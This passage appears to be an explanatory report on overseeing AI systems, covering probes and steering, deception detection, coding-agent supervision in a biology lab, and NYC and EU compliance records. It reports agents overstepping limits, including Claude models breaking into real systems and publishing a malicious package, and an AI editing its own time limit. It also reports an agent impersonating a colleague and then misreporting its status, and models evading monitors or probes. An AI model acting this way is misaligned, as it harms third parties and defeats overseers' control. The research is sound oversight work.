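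Steering the model along the direction from missed towards caught cases worked best, but it still missed 60 of the 79 emergencies it had originally missed. Basu and colleagues calculated that direction from the same 144 emergencies they tested it on, so it might work less well on new patients. A hospital would also need to know how steering affects routine cases, because a model that called every case urgent would miss no emergencies.

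The gap between what Qwen's internals contain and what it does is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They subtracted the share of emergencies Qwen caught from the probe's AUROC, which is a different kind of quantity. The probe may also have had an easy task. Emergencies made up 66% of the messages doctors invented but only 6% of the real ones, so a classifier that could only tell invented messages from real ones would already have an AUROC of about 83%.

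The scoring was a bigger problem. Software classified each reply by looking for keywords, and it often missed advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better version of the software raised Qwen's original score from 45% to 73%, so about half the apparent misses were measurement errors. Fixing the scoring improved the results more than any of the steering methods did.

Other experiments have also found that errors detectable from a model's internals are hard to correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe that separated correct from incorrect reasoning well, even though the models expressed almost the same confidence in both. When a model made 12 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 88–91% of problems. But choosing the attempt that the probe rated least likely to be wrong did no better than choosing at random,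 and much worse than taking the most common answer. The probe may have mostly detected hard problems, which would let it predict errors across different problems without helping to choose between attempts at the same one.

The same researchers also blended activations from a correct attempt into an incorrect one. An equal blend reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 0% because the new activations didn't fit the rest of the computation. Steering brought modest gains, but strong steering made the smaller model worse.

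The choice of steering direction seems to matter. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on two models in which steering along a probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection* also found no gains from steering along such directions, but points to other research that improved results on long problems by following the path activations take through a correct solution.

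Steering can also cause unintended changes. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered models to change where they put the correct answer in multiple-choice questions they wrote. Steering with a classifier's direction altered other parts of the output in more than 10% of cases. Some questions became illogical, and some contained stray characters. In one case the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

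Some repairs do work. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed models through training and tested whether a probe could recover, from the models' internals, facts in the prompt that the models had got wrong. Steering with the probe's answer helped negligibly early in training but more later, at two model sizes.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also warn against concluding that a model has discarded the right answer just because a probe can find it when the model is wrong. If there are only two options, anyone who looks only at the model's errors can always name the right answer by picking the option the model rejected. They found no sign that, in the later stages of training, a probe of the model's internals did better on errors than a probe given only the model's scores for the possible answers.

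A probe can be useful even if steering fails. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. Suppose a probe catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of routine messages. Among 200 real messages with 12 emergencies, it would flag about 11 of the emergencies and 9 routine messages. A nurse could check those 20 messages in a reasonable time, and the model would not need to change.

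### How many samples a probe needs

Probes might also help with the rare dangerous conditions that ordinary tests miss. Srivastava calculates how much data a tester with a probe needs to estimate a model's average loss in real use. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of dangerous cases it flags plus the share of safe cases it doesn't flag, minus 1. A probe that classifies 90% of each correctly has a quality of 0.8, and one that flags cases at random has a quality of 0.

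The tester first corrects for the probe's mistakes. If the probe with quality 0.8 flags 18% of real inputs, the condition's true frequency is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%. Dividing by the quality, γ, also magnifies random error. If the flagged share is off by one percentage point, the estimate is off by 1.25 points for this probe and 2.5 points for one with quality 0.4.

To keep the error in the estimated loss within ε, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava's stated bound asks for

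m ≥ 18/(γ²ε²) · log(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from tests. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, a probe with quality 0.8 needs about 62,000 of each. Halving the quality to 0.4 quadruples this to about 247,000.

These sample sizes are sufficient under Srivastava's assumptions, but they don't show that white-box access solved the problem. His black-box testers had no samples from real use, whereas this tester has tens of thousands. If the tester could also score the model's outputs on those samples, averaging about 740 scores would give the same accuracy without a probe. A probe is more useful when nobody can score real outputs, for instance because the harm appears months later.

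Even then, the bound looks too optimistic for very rare conditions. If a condition arises in 1 of 100,000 test inputs, 62,000 tests will more likely than not include no example of it. The tester could use the probe to estimate how common the condition is in real use, but would not know how badly the model behaves when the condition arises. The tester also needs to know the probe's error rates, and measuring them requires labelled examples of the condition.

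### Whether interpretability can find deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, comparing its long-term aim to a medical scan. A developer would scan a model for problems such as deception, train the model to correct them, and scan again to check whether the training had worked. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems with such scans by 2027.

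A month later Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that nobody should rely on such a scan alone. Current tools are incomplete and error-prone, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He thought behavioural tests couldn't provide high reliability either. He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, since each might catch what the others missed.

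Work in 2026 strengthens Amodei's case that a model's internals contain useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a tool that turns activations into text did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This could help an outside auditor who has access to a model but not its training data.

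But Nanda's conclusion about reliability still holds. Finding a planted fault doesn't show how many natural faults the same tool would miss, and the figures for Mythos Preview suggest that an internal check can miss even what a model openly writes. A probe for deception is also harder to test than one for medical emergencies. Doctors can agree on which patients need urgent care, but researchers have few confirmed examples of models deceiving people for their own reasons, so they can't easily measure the probe's error rates.

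The failures of steering do not bear directly on Amodei's treatment, which was training. Basu and colleagues changed only the activations while the models ran, and they think changing the weights might work better. But if training rewards a model for a low score on a deception probe, the model may learn to produce activations that score low even when it is deceiving, much as Li and colleagues' agents learned wording that got past fixed monitors. A scan after training would then look clean whether or not the deception had stopped. A developer who trains a model this way therefore needs separate evidence that the deception has stopped, such as behavioural tests and probes not used in the training.

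## Coding agents in a biology laboratory

Most people who supervise AI agents see the finished work and, if they look, the agent's code and a log of its steps, but they can't read the model's activations. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes such supervision in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on ordinary analyses. The researchers run an agent on a set task, then examine its output and logs to decide whether a scientist would accept the method.

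### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every video frame, and the agent had to compare how the flies moved when the light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent instead copied one fly's data and used it for all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded.

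Invented speeds for five flies show why the final figure could not reveal the fault.

| Method | Speeds used (mm per second) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each fly | 6, 9, 10, 11, 14 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Copy one fly | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

A reviewer who sees only the average would accept both results. The speeds for each fly, or their standard deviation, would expose the copying, since five real animals almost never move at exactly the same speed. The agent's code would also show it. But the reviewer has to know that the laboratory averages the measurements from each fly first, and why. Without the variation between flies, nobody can tell whether the light affects flies in general or only the one the agent picked.

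Testing the agent on more groups of flies would also help. If the tolerance is 10%, three of the five flies above are close enough to the average to pass. An agent that copies an arbitrary fly would pass on one such group about 60% of the time, and on five in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

### A shift of one video frame

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance", when a leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The agent had to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise, and label speeds above 20 as swing. It also had to use a second file showing when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless when the fly is grooming itself or standing still.

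The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described an error that can occur when data passes between programs. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. Ryo was describing a known hazard rather than a fault in a particular run.

If a leg spends ten frames on the ground and then ten in the air, a one-frame shift mislabels only two frames in every 20, and the average stance still lasts ten frames. But every step starts and ends one frame off, which could ruin a comparison with anything else timed to the frame, such as a flash of light.

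Ryo's first check on this kind of analysis is to plot the left and right legs together. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, there is an error. This catches many errors but not the one-frame shift, because the lines still alternate when both are shifted equally. A reviewer could find the shift by stepping through the video at a few moments when a leg lifts, or by running the analysis on an artificial recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame. Either check takes minutes, but a reviewer is unlikely to think of it without knowing that the agent's work crossed between the two numbering systems.

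### Knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight of agents. The first is knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. The second is observation, the ability to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output. The third is control, the ability to direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools or requiring approval before it deletes a file. The fourth is timely intervention, such as pausing the agent or undoing its changes before errors build up.

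Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, partly because adding an approval pop-up takes less work than building a clear record of the agent's actions. Like Gaube and colleagues, they warn that users may then take the blame for failures they could not prevent, whatever duties their employer or the law gives them.

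In the case of the copied fly, Ryo's team had the necessary knowledge and could observe the agent's method after the run. That was soon enough because the run was a test and nobody had relied on the result. If a laboratory had already published the result, the same review would have come too late to prevent harm.

The team could have told the agent to average each fly's data first, but a prompt that spells out the method can, as one researcher put it, "smuggle a solution" into the test. If the agent then succeeded, the team would know that it can follow the method but not whether it would have chosen it. A shorter prompt reveals more of the agent's own assumptions. Ordinary users also have to decide how much to specify, because listing every step takes much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

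Control also fails if the agent can change its own limits. The company Sakana AI tested its system The AI Scientist with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit enforced by software the agent could not edit would have held.

These cases illustrate the four conditions, but they come from a few tasks and don't show how often each condition is missing. The conditions also leave out the last step of correction, which is confirming that the remedy worked. In the laboratory, that would mean running the agent again on new flies and checking both its method and its answer.

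### Ninety messages about one question

Giving reviewers the whole record creates the opposite problem of too much to read. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied Magentic-One, a team of five agents that plan, write code, run it, read files and browse the web. When asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages, with a log of 7,230 words, and answered incorrectly. They also answered a question about a baseball player's 1977 season incorrectly, after 71 messages and 6,368 words.

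The longer log takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Anyone who knows the right answer can spot the failure in seconds, but to find its cause they have to work out which message led to it. Five Microsoft developers told Epperson and colleagues that they usually saved all the messages in one text file and read it afterwards. Some messages, such as the output of code an agent had written, were hard to interpret even on their own.

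Errors often enter a run long before their symptoms appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a log of 90 messages, the error would enter near message 16 and the symptom would appear about 60 messages later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model did the analysis, and the figures describe what agents overlooked, not what a human reviewer would have missed. Still, they suggest that overseers often need help finding evidence more than they need longer logs.

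A supervisor can miss the problem in a short progress report as easily as in a long log. In another run in the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who saw only the latest status would have had no reason to worry. An alert that the agent had changed an account name, which was not part of its task, would have been far more useful.

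Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps that produced it. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from there, so the developer can test a suspected cause instead of inferring it from the log. In a study with 14 people, participants mostly gave the agents more specific instructions, simplified their tasks or changed their plans. They still had difficulty telling whether an edit had made a difference. If the agents would succeed in 30% of reruns without any edit, for instance, a single success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped.

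### Reviewers' attention and skill

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent. They give no figures, but if an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 100, and each log takes half an hour to read, a reviewer has to read for about 50 hours per serious error.

Medicine has better measurements of how people review automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The very experienced radiologists were therefore less prone to automation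 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, but they still showed it.

Relying on AI may also erode the skill that provides this protection. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

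Neither study involved coding agents, and reading a scan differs from reviewing an analysis, but the laboratory faces a similar risk. Ryo knows what data from a walking fly should look like because he has worked with it himself. A student who has always left that work to an agent may never learn which plots should make them suspicious.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' attention directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also needs this catch rate to judge the agent properly.

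### Corrected work can hide a weakening agent

Many organisations judge an AI system by the work that leaves the building, after people have corrected it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the resulting problem masking: the better the reviewers are at fixing errors, the less the finished work shows about the agent. If r is raw quality, the share of the agent's outputs that are right before review, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and fix, then

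corrected quality = r + (1 − r) · c.

Azevedo's masking index is corrected quality divided by raw quality. In his example, the agent gets about 66.7% of its work right and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. Corrected quality is then 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.7 = 0.9, and the index is 0.9/0.667 = 1.35, so the agent looks 35% better than it is.

The table starts with Azevedo's figures and adds two ways in which the same agent might decline.

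| | Raw quality | Catch rate | Corrected quality | Masking index | Corrections per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 66.7% | 70% | 90% | 1.35 | 233 |
| Agent weakens | 50% | 70% | 85% | 1.70 | 350 |
| Agent weakens and reviewers work harder | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1.80 | 400 |

When reviewers catch 70% of errors, a drop of ten percentage points in raw quality lowers corrected quality by only three. In the last row, corrected quality is still 90%, although the agent now gets half its work wrong and the reviewers make 72% more corrections. A manager whose dashboard shows only corrected quality would see no reason to act.

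The masking index doesn't identify the cause either, because it also rises when reviewers improve and the agent stays the same. The overseer needs the raw quality, and can find it by subtracting the share of outputs that reviewers corrected from the corrected quality. In the last row, this gives 90% − 40% = 50%. This works only if someone measures corrected quality independently, for example by checking a sample a second time. If the dashboard counts everything that passed review as correct, it will show 100% however many errors the reviewers missed.

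A masked decline can end abruptly. So far, the reviewers have checked every output. If they have time for only some, Azevedo shows that the share they must check to reach a target quality p is at least

(p − r) / ((1 − r) · c).

If the target is for 85% of outputs to be acceptable and reviewers catch 70% of the bad outputs they check, they must check 79% of outputs when 66.7% are acceptable before review, and all of them when 50% are. If the agent does any worse than that, they can't meet the target even by checking everything.

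The formulas assume that reviewers never make correct work worse and that every error is equally easy to catch. Azevedo, an independent researcher, supports his framework with simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, not field data. But the warning about corrected quality rests on little more than arithmetic. Ryo's team avoids the problem by scoring the agents' work before anyone fixes it. A laboratory that used the same agents every day and repaired their scripts would have to save the original versions to know whether the agents were getting worse.

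### What reasoning text revealed in 2026

Reasoning text can show why an agent took a step, which a list of its actions often can't. Passi and Singh are sceptical of reasoning text because an agent's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic's investigation of several security incidents in 2026 shows how much this text can reveal and how it can mislead.

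In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code, and 15 outside machines installed it.

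The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

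The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet", then decided one step later that it was probably in a simulation. It admitted possible harm more often (27% of the time, compared with 13%) when investigators said that the operators would not see its answer.

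The investigators then edited the record and reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, much as AGDebugger's users do. When they added clearer signs that the network was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

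These results suggest that the model was reckless as well as mistaken, which calls for changes to its training. If it had only been honestly mistaken, clearer information about its surroundings might have been enough. The reasoning text alone could not show which was true, because a model might write that it is in a simulation in either case.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning text was a better guide to what it did. The model wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. None of the original prompts stated exactly which systems the model was allowed to attack, and this result suggests that doing so would be a simple improvement.

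Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and models' answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it also found that a model's biased reasoning can mislead an automated monitor that reads it. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, partly on the basis of 25 expert interviews, that AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The decline that Taylor and colleagues reported in December concerns the general properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour, not reasoning text alone, but it is a reason not to rely on that text as the only record.

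### Information that came too late

Stopping the incidents would have required much less information than explaining them, which took months. In the Mythos 5 run, the model reached the real internet at about its 30th action, decided to publish the package by about the 70th, and succeeded in publishing it at around the 1,400th. The incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so overseers probably had plenty of time to step in.

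The most useful signal would have been an alarm for any connection from the test environment to the internet. The environment was supposed to be offline, so a single connection was reason enough to stop the test, whether the model was mistaken, reckless or both. PyPI removed the package within an hour without knowing anything about the model's reasoning.

Anthropic found the incidents much later, by searching old records. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also had internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a transcript from January, so evidence of a break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven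 months. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found no further incidents of similar severity.

An alarm also has to distinguish a problem from normal work. Anthropic found that safeguards in its released products would have blocked the three main incidents, but it doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. These tests require hacking, so an alarm that goes off at every hacking attempt also flags authorised work. Checking where the model connects can distinguish the authorised target from a stranger's computer.

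The later investigation still produced information that could help prevent another incident. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Instructions given at the start of a long run may therefore lose their effect, which is a good reason to enforce important limits outside the model as well.

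Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious, partly because none of them combined signs of a real network with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. This suggests that something in the newer models' training helped, but the company found no single root cause. The newer models did harm only when they had written that the setting was fake, which it was, so they may behave differently on a real network.

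The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident, in which agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access, reassessed its test design and began monitoring tests as they run. By the start of October it was able to resume most of its testing.

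## Compliance records under New York City and European Union law

After its incident, AISI chose which activity to monitor. Lawmakers can make that choice for organisations that use AI by requiring particular signals. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The European Union's AI Act instead requires high-risk systems to have a human overseer who can understand and override them. Regulators check compliance with both laws largely through records, but these can look the same whether or not the tool is fair or the overseer is attentive.

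### How the impact ratio works

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Every year, an independent auditor must carry out a "bias audit" of each tool. The employer has to post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These duties fall on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors.

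The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose two firms use the same CV-scoring tool alongside an interview and a written test. The firm that gives the tool 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each needs an audit, but the firm that gives the tool 30% and the others 35% each does not.

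Auditors calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is

its selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

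US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although using the tool may violate other laws against discrimination.

### Three tools with a perfect ratio

The impact ratio depends only on how many people a tool selects from each group, not on whether those people are qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of each are qualified, and three tools each select 50 men and 50 women.

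| | Qualified men selected | Qualified women selected | Qualified applicants rejected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tool B | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Tool C | 50 | 10 | 40, all women | 1.0 |

Tools A, B and C all have the same published ratio. Tool A makes no mistakes. Tool B does no better than random selection. Tool C identifies every qualified man but rejects four out of five qualified women and selects unqualified women in their place. The employer should keep A, replace B, and find out why C is inaccurate for women, perhaps because its makers trained it mostly on men's careers.

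To tell the tools apart, the employer needs to know which applicants were qualified. This is hard because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. The employer could have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's output. They would find that none of the applicants tool A rejected were qualified, but half of those tool B rejected were.

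The ratio can also be misleading about who gets selected. If 50 men and 50 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews a quarter as often as men. Gerchick and colleagues list metrics that don't match how employers use their tools among the main weaknesses of these audits.

Another weakness is missing data, since applicants often don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, while another 100 applicants don't state their sex. If those are 50 men, of whom the tool selected 30, and 50 women, of whom it selected 10, the true ratio is about 0.69. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

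### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports how many employers published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and contacted the employers.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
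|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no notice on its website might not use an automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send notices by email. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to publish. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm that some employers comply but can't confirm that any particular employer is breaking the law.

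The compliance rate is therefore unknown, because it is unclear how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If 20 did, the 18 that posted audits would represent 90% compliance, and the city could take no further action. If 200 did, compliance would be 9%, and the city would need to enforce the law much more actively. Searching more websites would not show how many employers used covered tools. Asking employers helped only a little. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

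The published ratios will also make hiring tools look fairer than they are if employers with poor results tend not to publish them. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, such as 0.6, because it could help someone win a discrimination case that costs them more than the fine for breaking Local Law 144. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation.

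Even a committed researcher has trouble following a tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by early November 2024, and noticed that employers and auditors often replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Anyone who wanted to check whether an employer had fixed a low ratio from an earlier year would have needed to save a copy of the old audit.

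Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository and rules for preserving old audits. These would make published audits easier to find and compare, but an employer's absence from the repository, like the absence of an audit from its website, would not show whether it was breaking the law or was exempt. To resolve this, the city could require every large employer to file a short declaration, even if it uses no covered tool. An employer that claimed an exemption would have to give its reasons, such as the weight it places on the tool's score. Failing to file would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

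### An audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one case the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

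The number of complaints was therefore a poor indicator of the number of violations. Few complaints could mean that employers were obeying the law, that applicants didn't know a tool had rejected them, or that the helpline had sent callers elsewhere. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its complaint system lost most of the test calls, so it would probably have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been widespread.

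The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditors' independence, the data they used and the quality of the audits. The department had not followed its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Reading the information it already had more carefully would have helped more than getting additional information about the companies.

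The 32 companies in both reviews came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the reviews could reveal bad audits but not missing ones. To find an employer that had ignored the law completely, the department would have needed other sources, such as discrimination complaints to federal agencies.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly and to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The accepted changes should help the department diagnose faults in the cases it sees, but it will still depend on others to notice most of them.

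This may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could reveal whether a company with a blank web page uses a covered tool. A subsequent rise in recorded violations could reflect better enforcement rather than worse behaviour by employers.

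### What Article 14 asks of a person

The AI Act treats many recruitment tools as high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The table pairs each of the five with a record that a company might keep as evidence.

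| The overseer must be able to | A possible record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A training certificate | Whether she would recognise an anomaly |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A warning on the screen | Whether the warning changes what she does |
| Interpret the output correctly | A manual | Whether she draws the right conclusion from a score |
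| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A log of overrides | Whether she overrides the right cases |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A successful test of the stop button | Whether she would press it in time |

European Union law requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is closer to what correction requires than the impact ratio in New York's law, because a person who understands a tool can look for the cause of its failure and choose a remedy. But compliance is harder to verify. Two auditors with the same data will calculate the same impact ratio, but may disagree about whether a recruiter properly understands a tool's limits.

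Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 will work, because it doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services
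- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law

A company that uses a recruitment tool therefore has about another year to decide what evidence of human oversight to collect.

### Records that can support a legal finding

Some of that evidence will come from logs, since Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Janssen argues that a company can keep such a log and still be unable to show that effective oversight was possible. Under his criterion of "evidentiary adequacy", a record must connect events to the relevant legal category and contain the relationship on which the finding depends, such as who had authority over a decision when it took effect.

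One of his examples is whether a human could have intervened. Suppose a hiring system recommends rejecting an applicant at 14:00:00, and the log shows that a recruiter approved the rejection five seconds later. At one company, the rejection goes out at 17:00 and the recruiter can reverse it until then. At another, it goes out at 14:00:06 and only her manager can reverse it. The logs are identical, but a human had a real chance to intervene only at the first company. An investigator could tell the cases apart if the log also recorded who could reverse the decision and until when.

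The claim that a record can't establish a fact it doesn't contain is close to a truism, and Janssen accepts that his criterion would be trivial if companies' records already included these details. The criterion is still useful as a checklist for people who design logs. They have to add the missing fields before a dispute arises, because an investigator can't work out afterwards what a recruiter was allowed to do on a particular afternoon if nobody wrote it down.

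The criterion is a minimum requirement. A company could meet it by filling in every field with false information, since it "buys legibility, not truthfulness", in Janssen's words. It also doesn't cover fairness, which is a pattern across many decisions, so an employer would need both the impact ratio and the detailed log. The log would still show only that the recruiter could have stepped in, not that she had read the application.

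### The case for override rates

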